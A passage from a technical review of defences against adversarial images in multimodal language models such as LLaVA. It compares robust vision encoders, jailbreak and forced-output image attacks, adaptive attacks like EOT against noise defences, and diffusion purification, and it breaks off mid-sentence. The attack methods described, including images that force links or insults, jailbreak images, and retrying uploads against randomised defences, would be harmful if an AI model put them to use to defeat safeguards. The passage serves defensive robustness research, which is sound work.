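Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with each encoder in the usual two stages and attacked the complete model. The table shows average scores on clean images and under their stronger attack at 8/255. Caption scores (CIDEr) cover COCO and Flickr30k. Question scores (percentage accuracy) cover VQAv2, TextVQA, OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge) and VizWiz (questions from blind people). They used 500 images from each dataset.

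| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54 | 14.19 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.63 | 11.18 | 46.37 | 13.12 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.33 | 7.26 | 36.60 | 10.12 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.71 | 34.39 | 45.81 | 22.40 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86 | 25.92 |

AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE by 28.5 points on captions and 11.7 points on questions under attack, and it also does better on clean images. The attack still removes more than half its caption score and half its accuracy on questions. A perturbation budget of 8/255 is twice what FARE was trained against, and attentive users might notice the noise.

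AdvXLCLIP-L also beats the larger AdvXL-G on every average, probably because AdvXL-G had an extra round of training on ImageNet. That training may have damaged details that don't help to tell ImageNet's classes apart, as TeCoA's training on class names did. On TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the picture, AdvXLCLIP-L scores 38.98 on clean images and AdvXL-G scores 22.64.

FARE's scores depend heavily on how hard the tester tries. These are the COCO scores at 8/255:

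| Encoder | Single attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| FARE | 48.55 | 17.91 |
| Sim-CLIP | 38.06 | 14.96 |
| AdvXL-G | 72.16 | 45.30 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 80.96 | 53.14 |

The single attack runs APGD for 100 steps against one human caption. The stronger one follows the newer of Schlarmann and colleagues' two attacks. Both use the same budget, but switching from the single attack to the stronger one lowers FARE's score by 63% and AdvXLCLIP-L's by 34%. Testing with only the single attack would make AdvXLCLIP-L, the large-scale encoder, look 1.7 times as good as FARE under attack, when the better estimate is three times.

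*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) used the same kind of attack and found similar results. On COCO at 4/255, LLaVA scored 73.60 with AdvXL-H and 76.59 with AdvXL-G, compared with 35.14 with FARE. On clean images, however, it scored higher with FARE (117.26) than with AdvXL-H (108.43) or AdvXL-G (110.40). Later work with AdvXLCLIP-L largely removed this trade-off between robustness and quality on clean images.

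Retraining the language model probably doesn't explain much of the gain. FARE's clean score of 117.26 is well above the 102.4 that Schlarmann and colleagues measured after only swapping the encoder, which suggests that the 2025 team also retrained LLaVA around FARE. Under attack at 4/255, however, FARE's 35.14 is no better than the 40.9 it reached without retraining. The two tests used different image sizes and samples, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the encoder is the main source of the improvement.

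### Using two encoders, and attacks from other models

Using the original CLIP alongside a robust encoder could preserve CLIP's fine detail, but most of the robustness was lost when Malik and colleagues tried this with AdvXL-G. The clean COCO score rose from 110.40 with AdvXL-G alone to 125.94 with both encoders, but the score under the single attack at 4/255 fell from 93.21 to 18.07, not far above the 12.35 of CLIP alone. The attacker can concentrate on the weaker encoder, and the language model cannot tell which encoder's output is reliable.

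Transfer attacks were much less effective against the AdvXL encoders, unless the images were crafted with another AdvXL encoder. Images crafted at 8/255 on a LLaVA with FARE lowered the COCO score of a LLaVA with the original CLIP to 44.90, but left one with AdvXL-G at 104.55. Images crafted with AdvXL-H lowered the AdvXL-G model's score further, to 95.12. All these models used the same language model, so sharing one evidently does little to help an attack transfer. Part of the protection may come from how few people use AdvXL, and that part would shrink if AdvXL became as popular as CLIP.

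### Adversarial training of the whole model

Developers can also run adversarial training on LLaVA itself. Malik and colleagues did this in the second stage of LLaVA's training, which uses instructions and answers. They ran three PGD steps at 4/255 on each image to make the correct answer unlikely, then updated the projection network and the language model to give that answer, keeping the encoder frozen.

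With the original CLIP encoder, the training meant to protect the model lowered its performance and left it more vulnerable to attack. The average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the single attack at 4/255, the caption score dropped from 9.6 to 3.3. Under the stronger attack at 8/255, performance was close to zero.

A plausible explanation is that the training examples contradict each other. Suppose an attack gives a photograph of a train the embedding of a birthday cake. The language model then has to learn to answer "train" for that embedding, while clean photographs of cakes teach it to answer "cake" for nearly the same one. It can't do both, so it may learn to rely less on the image and more on common answers, which would also lower its scores on clean images. With a robust encoder, the attacked photograph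 keeps an embedding much like a train's, so the examples don't conflict.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the same failure in *Double Visual Defense*. When they tried adversarial instruction training on a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the resulting model was completely broken. The failure therefore doesn't seem to be specific to one team's settings. But Malik and colleagues report results for ordinary CLIP only with the encoder frozen, so they haven't ruled out that a longer run that also trains the encoder could succeed.

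The same training improved robustness when it started from AdvXLCLIP-L. Under the stronger attack at 8/255, the average caption score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and question accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, the caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and question accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. The gain on questions under attack is fairly convincing, because accuracy rose on all four datasets. The gain on captions is small enough to doubt, because changing the number of PGD steps in training from three to one or five moved the score by about a point, and repeating the training might move it as much.

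When Malik and colleagues also updated the encoder during this stage, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, which is lower than the score without adversarial training in LLaVA. They conclude that developers should not train a robust encoder any further. The second stage has only 665,000 examples, and fitting the encoder to them may undo part of what it learned from web-scale data.

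### Forced sentences

Malik and colleagues also tried to force the model to output a web link, an instruction to reset a password or an insult. They tested each target on 25 COCO images, using 10,000 APGD steps. With the original CLIP encoder, the attack succeeded nearly every time at perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. FARE gave partial protection at 4/255, but most of the attacks succeeded at 8/255. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the model resisted the attacks at both budgets and still wrote good captions, whether or not LLaVA itself had adversarial training.

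This makes FARE look somewhat less robust, because the attacks it withstood in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests went no higher than 4/255. Its protection against planted messages seems to fail once the noise goes slightly above the budget it was trained for. That matters most when the attacker doesn't need to hide the noise, or plants the picture where nobody will look at it closely.

### Training CLIP from scratch under attack

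The AdvXL encoders began as classifiers, and Malik and colleagues adapted them to LLaVA. Wang, Xie and colleagues instead built ΔCLIP, a robust replacement for CLIP. They trained the encoder on DataComp-1B, which contains about 1.4 billion image-text pairs from the web. Half of the captions were original, and half were synthetic with richer descriptions. The training used CLIP's loss while an attack altered the images to match the wrong texts. The text encoder was a separate network, trained beforehand on clean data and then frozen.

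Training started with small images and weak attacks to save compute. The first stage used images of 112 × 112 pixels and two PGD steps, the second 224 × 224 pixels and three steps, and the third 336 × 336 pixels and four steps. With patches of 14 × 14 pixels, an image has 64 patches in the first stage and 576 in the third, so most of the learning could happen on images that took much less compute to process.

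The table shows zero-shot accuracy. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. TeCoA and FARE are the versions trained at 4/255.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet-A, 4/255 | ObjectNet, 4/255 | Sketch, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
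| TeCoA | 74.9 | 42.5 | 3.0 | 13.1 | 34.3 |
| FARE | 70.8 | 35.4 | 2.6 | 9.7 | 30.9 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 60.0 | 21.6 | 42.9 | 57.4 |

ΔCLIP's lead is largest on the images that look least like ImageNet, as one would expect if TeCoA and FARE learned to resist attacks mainly on photographs like those they trained on. ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the others (ViT-H instead of ViT-L), which probably explains some of the lead.

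Wang and colleagues claim that the extra robustness comes at "little-to-no cost" on clean images. That is fair for ImageNet, and ΔCLIP matches photographs with captions better than the original CLIP does. But the claim doesn't hold for ImageNet-A, where ΔCLIP's clean accuracy is 46.1%, compared with 77.5% for the original CLIP. An ordinary CLIP model trained on other public data scores only 46.5% there, so the loss may come from the choice of training data rather than from the adversarial training.

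They then put ΔCLIP into LLaVA and added adversarial instruction training, much as Malik and colleagues did later. They report that the resulting model, Δ²LLaVA, improved on earlier robust models by about 30% on captions under attack and about 20% on questions. It is unclear from these round figures whether the captioning gain is in CIDEr points or relative to the old score, so it can't be compared with Malik and colleagues' 28.5 points. Both teams agree that most of the protection comes from the encoder and that adversarial training of the whole model adds to it.

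Ordinary pixel attacks on Δ²LLaVA also produced legible text in the image that misled the model, even though they were not designed to produce text. This suggests that meaningless noise no longer worked well, so the attacker had to change what the picture visibly contained.

### Is closeness to CLIP really the limit?

Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's low scores under strong attack to the requirement that its embeddings stay close to CLIP's. AdvXLCLIP-L doesn't have this requirement, but it also had far more adversarial training than FARE, and none of these experiments changes one factor without the other. The obvious test would be to train FARE on a billion images with its loss unchanged.

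Dropping the requirement to stay close to CLIP seems to add little robustness unless developers also use much more data. TeCoA offers some indirect evidence, because it trained on the same ImageNet photographs as FARE without that requirement. If closeness to CLIP were the main limit, TeCoA should be much more robust than FARE. It leads FARE by 7.1 points under attack on ImageNet itself, but ImageNet's class names were its training targets. On ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the sketches, its lead is only 0.4 to 3.4 points, whereas ΔCLIP leads TeCoA by 18.6 to 29.8.

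Malik and colleagues also say that training on images and text together matters more than scale alone. They cite the poor result of ViT-B/16, which was trained on ImageNet labels without any text. But that encoder was also small and trained on little data, so its result doesn't show how well large-scale training would work without text. None of these studies tested an encoder that was adversarially trained on images alone at web scale.

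Whichever explanation is right, a developer who can use AdvXLCLIP-L and retrain LLaVA will get a much more robust model than one who swaps in FARE. The explanation matters for developers who can't retrain, because a version of FARE trained on far more data might close part of the gap while still working with existing models.

### Getting more out of ImageNet

Other researchers have kept the cheap approach, with two passes over ImageNet and a simple swap of the encoder, and have looked for a better training signal. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *AdPO*, borrowed one from preference optimisation, a technique that teaches language models to favour answers people like. Their method first gets a small multimodal model to describe both a clean image $x$ and its attacked version $z$. The description of the clean image, $y_w$, is the preferred answer, and that of the attacked image, $y_l$, is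 the rejected one. The first part of the loss is

$$L_P = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid z)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the current model gives to a description, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the good description ten times as likely and the bad one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49.

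This part teaches the model to avoid the wrong description of an attacked image without teaching it the right one. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second part, which makes the model more likely to give the attacked image the clean image's description. Training changes only the vision encoder. The small model's language model has 450 million parameters, which keeps the training compute near FARE's. The finished encoder then goes into LLaVA-1.5.

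The weight $\lambda$ on the second part of the loss sets the balance between clean and robust performance, but the preprint is inconsistent about the direction. According to one passage, a higher $\lambda$ improves robustness, and according to another, it improves clean performance. The first is more likely, since the second part of the loss deals only with attacked images.

The table compares the encoders trained at 4/255 in LLaVA-1.5.

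| Test | FARE | AdPO |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, clean | 102.4 | 109.2 |
| COCO captions, 4/255 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| VQAv2 questions, 4/255 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| TextVQA questions, 4/255 | 10.9 | 10.1 |

The FARE column matches Schlarmann and colleagues' published results exactly, and Liu and colleagues followed the same attack procedure, so the comparison is reasonable, although the image samples may differ. AdPO gains about seven points over FARE on captions, for both clean and attacked images, and little or nothing on questions. In forced-sentence tests at 4/255, none of 100 attempts succeeded against the AdPO encoder trained at 2/255, and three succeeded against the matching FARE encoder, a difference that could easily be chance.

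The ICLR 2026 version of *AdPO* calls its results state of the art, which holds at most among methods that train briefly on ImageNet. Malik and colleagues tested AdPO under their stronger attack and found it better than FARE but limited in much the same way. AdPO's gain of seven points is also small beside *Robust-LLaVA*'s lead of about 40 points over FARE on the same task at the same budget.

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines two training signals in a method called DAFT. The first, taken from FARE, is the squared distance between the attacked image's embedding and the original CLIP embedding of the clean image. The second pulls the attacked image's embedding towards its own caption and away from the most similar caption of any other image in the batch. For a photograph of a crane, that other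 caption might describe a giraffe, which is a harder and more useful comparison than a caption describing a plate of food.

Waseda and colleagues added a caption term to FARE's loss a year before the DAFT paper described its method as the first to use descriptive captions instead of class labels in adversarial training. DAFT differs from their method mainly in concentrating on the closest wrong caption.

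Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that DAFT beats earlier methods on classification, captioning and question answering. In one example, LLaVA with TeCoA or FARE describes a crane as a giraffe, while LLaVA with DAFT recognises it. These results are for attacks at 2/255, whereas Malik and colleagues' main comparison uses 8/255. FARE also does reasonably well at 2/255, so DAFT's advantage there is weak evidence about how it would perform at 8/255.

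### What the larger scale costs

ΔCLIP trains on DataComp-1B, which has about 1.4 billion images, roughly 1,100 times as many as ImageNet, the dataset FARE and AdPO use. In ΔCLIP's first stage, each image needs about three runs of the encoder, two for the attack and one for the update. One pass over the dataset therefore takes about 4.2 billion runs, compared with about 28 million for all of FARE's training. ΔCLIP uses smaller images but a larger network in this stage, so it needs roughly a hundred times as much computation as FARE. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that the extra computation for adversarial training is five to ten times that of ordinary CLIP training, which already requires a lot.

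Few organisations could afford this, but the AdvXL encoders are public, so a developer who starts from one needs to run only LLaVA's own training, on about 1.2 million examples. Adversarial training in the second stage adds three attack steps to every update. Each step runs through the language model as well as the encoder, so that stage takes about four times as much computation. FARE and AdPO remain the practical choices for a developer who can't retrain an existing model, but they give much less protection against a strong attack.

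## What do robust encoders fail to stop, and what do they cost?

A robust encoder doesn't help if the model would have complied with a harmful request anyway, or if the harmful content is plainly visible in the picture. Because the encoder processes every image, any detail it loses affects honest users too.

### Jailbreak images

Schlarmann and colleagues tested robust encoders against VisualAdv, a jailbreak attack that Qi and colleagues published in 2023. The attack optimises a single image to make the model comply with many different requests. For each encoder and perturbation budget, they attacked LLaVA-1.5 and paired the resulting image with 40 harmful prompts. The table shows how many of the 40 the model complied with. The TeCoA and FARE encoders in the table were trained at 4/255.

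| Perturbation budget | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

With FARE, LLaVA complied with 13 harmful requests even when the image was unaltered. A robust encoder can't be expected to lower that number, because it only counteracts what the perturbation adds. At 16/255, the perturbation added 12 harmful answers with CLIP and only 2 with FARE. The language model has to refuse the other 13 requests, and LLaVA-1.5 does this badly. Wei and colleagues found that even a blank image, which contains no perturbation, made this model comply more often.

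At 64/255, which is 16 times the budget used to train FARE, the perturbation added 24 harmful answers with CLIP and 10 with FARE. In the earlier cat and dog example, an attacker allowed 64 brightness steps could reverse even the 40-step difference that the network had learned to rely on.

The protection at 64/255 also depended on the type of request. With FARE, LLaVA complied with 9 of 11 prompts for attacks on people's identity, up from 3 without an adversarial image, but with 2 of 13 prompts about crime, up from 1. With CLIP, it complied with 9 of the crime prompts, up from 1.

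Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness because researchers are still developing jailbreak attacks. The counts are also small, and each row seems to depend on one image per encoder, so rerunning the same attack might change them noticeably.

### Toxic replies at larger budgets

Malik and colleagues ran the VisualAdv attack with about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection designed to draw toxic text from language models. The attacker had full access to each model. The table shows how many replies the Detoxify classifier rated as toxic in at least one way.

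| Encoder in LLaVA | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 196 | 252 | 261 |

Compared with the original CLIP, FARE roughly halves the number of toxic replies at an attack budget of 16/255 but increases it at 128/255. A budget of 128/255 lets the attacker turn a mid-grey pixel black or white, so the attack can practically redraw the picture. AdvXLCLIP-L, the encoder with large-scale adversarial training, is much more robust.

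The attack evidently didn't find the most harmful images. With CLIP, the count fell from 573 to 503 when the budget rose from 16/255 to 64/255. Any image allowed at 16/255 is also allowed at 64/255, so the attacker could have reused the 16/255 image and kept the count at 573. A better attack might therefore raise all the figures in the table, including those for AdvXLCLIP-L.

Malik and colleagues don't report how many replies were toxic with an unaltered image. For AdvXLCLIP-L, the number of toxic replies barely changes between perturbations of 64/255 and 128/255, so the prompts alone may cause most of them. If so, the encoder already blocks most of the perturbation's effect, and further progress would have to come from the language model.

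### Sim-CLIP+ and jailbreaks made on another model

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed Sim-CLIP+, which uses the same training loss as their earlier Sim-CLIP. They tested it in two versions of LLaVA, one built on Vicuna-7B and the other on Llama-2-13B, which has had more extensive safety training.

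One of the attacks, ImgJP, starts from random noise and optimises an image to make the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here's". Another, HADES, writes the harmful request into the image as visible text, then adds a generated picture and a perturbation. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack and language model | Original CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
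| ImgJP, Vicuna | 34.0 | 24.0 | 19.3 |
| ImgJP, Llama 2 | 28.0 | 18.3 | 15.0 |
| HADES violence, Vicuna | 96.0 | 77.0 | 72.3 |
| HADES violence, Llama 2 | 84.0 | 74.5 | 64.1 |
| HADES toxicity, Vicuna | 92.0 | 74.3 | 74.0 |
| HADES toxicity, Llama 2 | 82.0 | 76.3 | 73.3 |

Hossain and Imteaj made all these images on a different model, MiniGPT-4, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker who can optimise images directly against the robust encoder. The ImgJP test used only 25 harmful instructions, so each one changes the score by four percentage points, and Sim-CLIP+'s lead over FARE is about one instruction on each language model.

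Hossain and Imteaj also tested VisualAdv with 100 prompts. At a budget of 128/255, the Llama 2 version gave toxic replies 61% of the time with CLIP, 33% with FARE and 30% with Sim-CLIP+. FARE looks far better here than in Malik and colleagues' test at the same budget, probably because Malik and colleagues attacked FARE and Sim-CLIP+ directly and Hossain and Imteaj did not. Hossain and Imteaj describe making only two VisualAdv images, one for each budget, on a single LLaVA model, and may have reused them for every encoder.

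Their VisualAdv results also contain an error. In four rows, the share of replies with any of six toxic attributes is lower than the share for one of those attributes, which is impossible. For example, one row gives 43% for "any" and 48% for "toxicity". Small differences between the defences in that test are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

### When the encoder reads the picture correctly

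Even with Sim-CLIP+, 64% to 74% of the HADES attacks succeeded. Visible text is hard for a robust encoder to stop because encoders normally have to read text in images. FARE's training treats a picture with a harmful request written across it as an ordinary image. Even if FARE matched CLIP's clean embeddings perfectly, the language model would receive the same request as it would with CLIP and be just as likely to comply.

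An embedding-based detector has the same problem. A screenshot of a harmful request can have much the same kind of embedding as a screenshot of a recipe, so it may not look abnormal. Flagging it requires a system that evaluates what the text says.

It is less clear why robust encoders reduced HADES's success. HADES includes a perturbation, and a robust encoder may have weakened that part of the attack. Robust encoders also tend to read text less well, so the language model may have received a garbled request. Any protection from poor reading would be accidental, and it would disappear with a robust encoder that reads as well as CLIP. The published results don't separate the two effects.

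These encoders also weren't trained to resist adversarial patches, such as stickers. A patch attack changes only a small area of the image, but it can change the pixels there by any amount. A 50 × 50 pixel patch covers only about 2% of a 336 × 336 image, but it can turn a black pixel white, a change of 255 steps instead of 4. Hossain and Imteaj cite AdvCLIP, an attack that produces patches able to deceive CLIP on many tasks. Neither they nor the other two teams tested robust encoders against patches, so the results above don't show that these encoders protect against them.

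### What clean images lose

The table shows how FARE and TeCoA performed on clean images in Schlarmann and colleagues' experiments. The first four rows give zero-shot accuracy, and the last three are for LLaVA-1.5. TextVQA contains questions about text in pictures, SQA-I contains science questions with images, and POPE contains questions about whether a given object is present.

| Test | Original CLIP | FARE, trained at 2/255 | FARE, trained at 4/255 | TeCoA, trained at 4/255 |
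|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 datasets | 73.1 | 67.0 | 61.1 | 54.2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 25.4 | 18.3 | 22.5 |
| Car models | 77.9 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 99.3 | 98.5 | 96.0 | 93.4 |
| TextVQA | 37.1 | 31.9 | 27.6 | 20.7 |
| SQA-I | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 59.9 |
| POPE | 84.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 | 72.2 |

FARE trained at 4/255 loses an average of 12 points of accuracy, but the loss varies widely between datasets. It is about 3 points on everyday objects, while accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite images drops from 62.6% to 18.3%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among its ten classes. Training at 2/255 reduces the loss on most datasets but hardly helps on EuroSAT. FARE was trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs of objects, so it had little opportunity to learn which details matter in a satellite image. An operator with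 specialised images would need to test a robust encoder on those images, because a good average could be badly misleading.

FARE loses little accuracy on science questions, perhaps because the language model can answer many of them from its own knowledge. It loses much more on TextVQA, where answers depend on fine detail in the image.

POPE tests whether a model hallucinates, meaning that it reports objects that aren't in the image. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of present objects that the model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. Schlarmann and colleagues interpret the lower scores as more hallucination, but a model can also get a low F1 score by overlooking objects that are there.

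Malik and colleagues' POPE results suggest that replacing CLIP with FARE makes LLaVA miss objects much more often but doesn't make it invent more. They report both F1 and accuracy, and POPE asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects, so we can calculate the rate of each kind of error. LLaVA found about 81% of the objects that were present with CLIP, but only about 66% with FARE. It wrongly reported roughly 6% of absent objects with either encoder.

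The large-scale encoders lose less. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA around each encoder and got these scores on clean images:

| Test | Original CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L | AdvXLCLIP-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 121.30 | 108.69 | 120.31 | 122.66 |
| OKVQA questions | 56.32 | 52.40 | 53.80 | 54.92 |
| TextVQA questions | 42.86 | 31.00 | 38.98 | 42.26 |

AdvXLCLIP-H nearly matches CLIP even at reading text, probably in part because it is a larger network. On POPE, AdvXLCLIP-L scored 83.42 F1, compared with 86.35 for CLIP and 77.06 for FARE. Adversarial training of LLaVA itself raised the score to 84.80 but lowered performance on captioning and question answering with clean images.

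Hossain and Imteaj report almost no drop in performance for Sim-CLIP+. It scored 122.3 on COCO with Llama 2, compared with 121.9 for CLIP, and improved accuracy on OKVQA. Malik and colleagues found a substantial drop for Sim-CLIP, which is trained with the same loss function. It scored 106.80 on COCO, compared with 121.30 for CLIP, and its TextVQA accuracy was 24.86%, compared with 42.86%. Hossain and Imteaj tested only captions and OKVQA, so their results wouldn't have shown the damage to the model's ability to read text in images.

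### How common would attacks have to be?

A robust encoder gives up some accuracy on every clean image in return for better answers on adversarial ones. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, the switch from CLIP to FARE lowered LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 questions from 74.5% to 68.3% on clean images and raised it from 0% to 30.5% under attack at 4/255. If a share $p$ of images is adversarial, FARE gives more correct answers overall when

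$$68.3(1-p) + 30.5p > 74.5(1-p)$$

This holds only if $p$ is above about 17%. For AdvXLCLIP-L, the same calculation with Malik and colleagues' average question scores at 8/255 gives a threshold of about 9%.

Few operators are likely to see that many attacks, so average accuracy is a poor reason to adopt a robust encoder. But the calculation treats all wrong answers as equally bad, and a planted link to a fraudulent website can do far more harm than a mistake about the colour of a bus. Robust encoders are much better at blocking forced sentences than at preserving correct answers, so an operator whose model can send emails or make payments might reasonably accept the loss of accuracy even if attacks are very rare.

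### Fog, low contrast and misleading labels

Robust encoders can also do worse than CLIP on images that are difficult for natural reasons. Malik and colleagues applied 15 common corruptions to COCO photographs at five levels of severity. The table shows what percentage of its captioning score LLaVA lost between the mildest and most severe levels.

| Corruption | Original CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
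|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.47 | 84.34 | 60.80 |
| Low contrast | 31.20 | 93.99 | 94.88 |
| Motion blur | 21.56 | 61.42 | 47.04 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.88 | 55.67 | 31.17 |
| JPEG compression | 10.66 | 7.73 | 2.98 |

FARE's performance fell more than CLIP's on 13 of the 15 corruptions, and AdvXLCLIP-L's did on 10. AdvXLCLIP-L did slightly worse than FARE on low contrast, although Malik and colleagues say that their large-scale encoders are more resilient than the other robust encoders across all corruption types. The drops were smaller for question answering than for captioning. On VQAv2, for example, performance under low contrast fell 13% for CLIP, 31% for FARE and 37% for AdvXLCLIP-L.

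Adversarial training may explain the results for fog and low contrast. Suppose two objects normally differ by 40 brightness steps, and fog reduces the difference to 4. An encoder trained at 4/255 has learned to ignore differences that small, while the original CLIP can still use them. JPEG compression favors the robust encoder, since it mainly disturbs fine detail that this encoder doesn't rely on.

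*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung et al., 2026) found a similar weakness in an audit of 22 models, six of which were robust versions of CLIP (four FARE and two TeCoA). One test used ImageNet-A, 7,500 unaltered photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong but that people label correctly about 90% of the time. Robust CLIP's accuracy was 34.17%, lower than ordinary CLIP's.

It also did worse than ordinary CLIP on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading printed or handwritten labels attached, where its accuracy was 31.6%. This is a little surprising, because an encoder that reads poorly should be harder to mislead with text. The robust encoders may have had trouble recognising the objects themselves, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish those errors from ones caused by the labels.

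Jia and colleagues conclude that robust CLIP can make natural weaknesses worse even when its ImageNet accuracy is comparable to CLIP's. That comparison favors FARE and TeCoA, which were trained on ImageNet. SigLIP2, a newer family of encoders trained on image-text pairs, had the best results overall. Their audit didn't include pixel attacks with a perturbation budget, so these results don't show that SigLIP2 would withstand PGD.

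Jia and colleagues used a search algorithm to find descriptions that led an image generator to produce misleading pictures of animals, such as green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. Ordinary CLIP classified only 38.25% of these pictures correctly.

### Evidence on commercial models

It is unclear whether any commercial model uses a robust encoder or an embedding-based detector. A search for system cards (developers' public reports on a model's tests and safeguards) from 2025 and 2026 found none that names either defence. This is only weak evidence that developers don't use them, because they might keep such a defence secret to make evasion harder.

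Of these experiments, a transfer test by Malik and colleagues comes closest to an attack on a closed model. They crafted images at 16/255 against five public encoders at once and asked each version of LLaVA to describe 100 of them. GPT-4 judged whether each description identified the main object. The two AdvXLCLIP encoders were 10% to 12% more accurate than the next-best robust ones. This suggests that a robust encoder could provide some protection even if attackers never obtained its weights, but the targets were still versions of LLaVA, without the other safeguards that a commercial service might have.

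## Can an existing encoder be protected by processing the image or its embedding?

An operator who can't retrain a multimodal language model, or doesn't want to lose the detail that a robust encoder discards, can keep the ordinary encoder and process its input or output. The simplest method adds random noise to the image. Others clean the image with a diffusion model, correct the embedding, or replace it with the nearest entry from a fixed list. These defences take far less computation than large-scale adversarial training, and some barely affect clean images. But their best results come from tests against attackers who didn't know about the defence or couldn't compute gradients through it.

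### Why random noise helps

Malik and colleagues added Gaussian or uniform noise to each image before passing it to a LLaVA model with the original CLIP encoder. The model's scores under attack rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and its performance on clean images stayed largely intact.

They also compared the embeddings of attacked images with those of the clean originals, using the outputs of LLaVA's projection network. The average cosine similarity was 0.53 without noise and rose to 0.71 as they increased the noise, which narrowed the angle from about 58 degrees to 45. In LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial training, the similarity was about 0.95 (18 degrees) with or without noise. Noise therefore undoes only part of the shift in ordinary CLIP, but this is evidently enough to recover many answers.

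Adding noise can weaken an attack because a real network's response to one pixel depends on the others. PGD tunes its pattern to the responses at one exact image. Noise changes those responses, so parts of the pattern stop working together. In the earlier example of a network that responds equally strongly to every pixel value, noise would barely affect the attack, which is nearly six hundred times as effective as random noise of the same strength.

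Malik and colleagues explain this geometrically. Clean images lie in a broad region that the encoder learned from a huge number of examples, so moderate noise moves their embeddings only a little. An attack must keep the pixels close to the original while moving the embedding far away, and the attacked image ends up in a fragile region that ordinary images don't occupy. Their measurements fit this account. Noise moved attacked embeddings much further than clean ones in ordinary CLIP, but about equally far in the robust model.

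Earlier work found that attacked embeddings may instead look unusually stable under very weak noise, presumably because such a small change doesn't move the image out of the region that the attack found.

Too much noise also lowers scores on clean images, so an operator has to choose a level that disrupts attacks but leaves the picture readable.

Changing the text prompt takes even less work, but it hardly helped the ordinary model. Malik and colleagues tried prompts warning that the image might contain adversarial changes, and prompts with random strings or sentences added. Earlier tests with a weaker attack had made such prompts look more useful.

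### Attacking through the noise

An attacker who knows about the noise can look for a pattern that works on most noisy versions of the image. The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. It maximises the average loss over random noise $\eta$:

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[L(z+\eta)\right]$$

To run EOT, the attacker draws several noisy copies of the image at each step, averages their gradients and updates the image using the average. Suppose one pattern produces a loss of 10 without noise but an average of only 1 with it, while another produces 6 without noise and an average of 5 with it. An ordinary attack selects the first pattern, which fails against the defence, while EOT selects the second. With ten copies per step, EOT takes about ten times as much computation.

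Malik and colleagues added EOT to their stronger attack, covering the range of noise that the operator used. The noise still improved the model's performance substantially, but they state that it does not protect against fully adaptive white-box attackers.

The caution is sensible because the remaining gain may come partly from the difficulty of optimising an average over noise. The EOT attacker already had the model's weights and the range of the noise, so a stronger attacker would mainly need more noisy copies, more optimisation steps or a better loss.

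Randomness also lets a persistent attacker benefit from retrying the same image. If a jailbreak image works on 10% of noise draws, a user who uploads it seven times has about a 52% chance of at least one success.

### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean adversarial images. The procedure has three steps:

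1. Software mixes the image with Gaussian noise, to drown out the attacker's pattern.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise over a series of steps and fills in lost detail from what it has learned about ordinary pictures.
3. The encoder processes the cleaned image.

The first step computes

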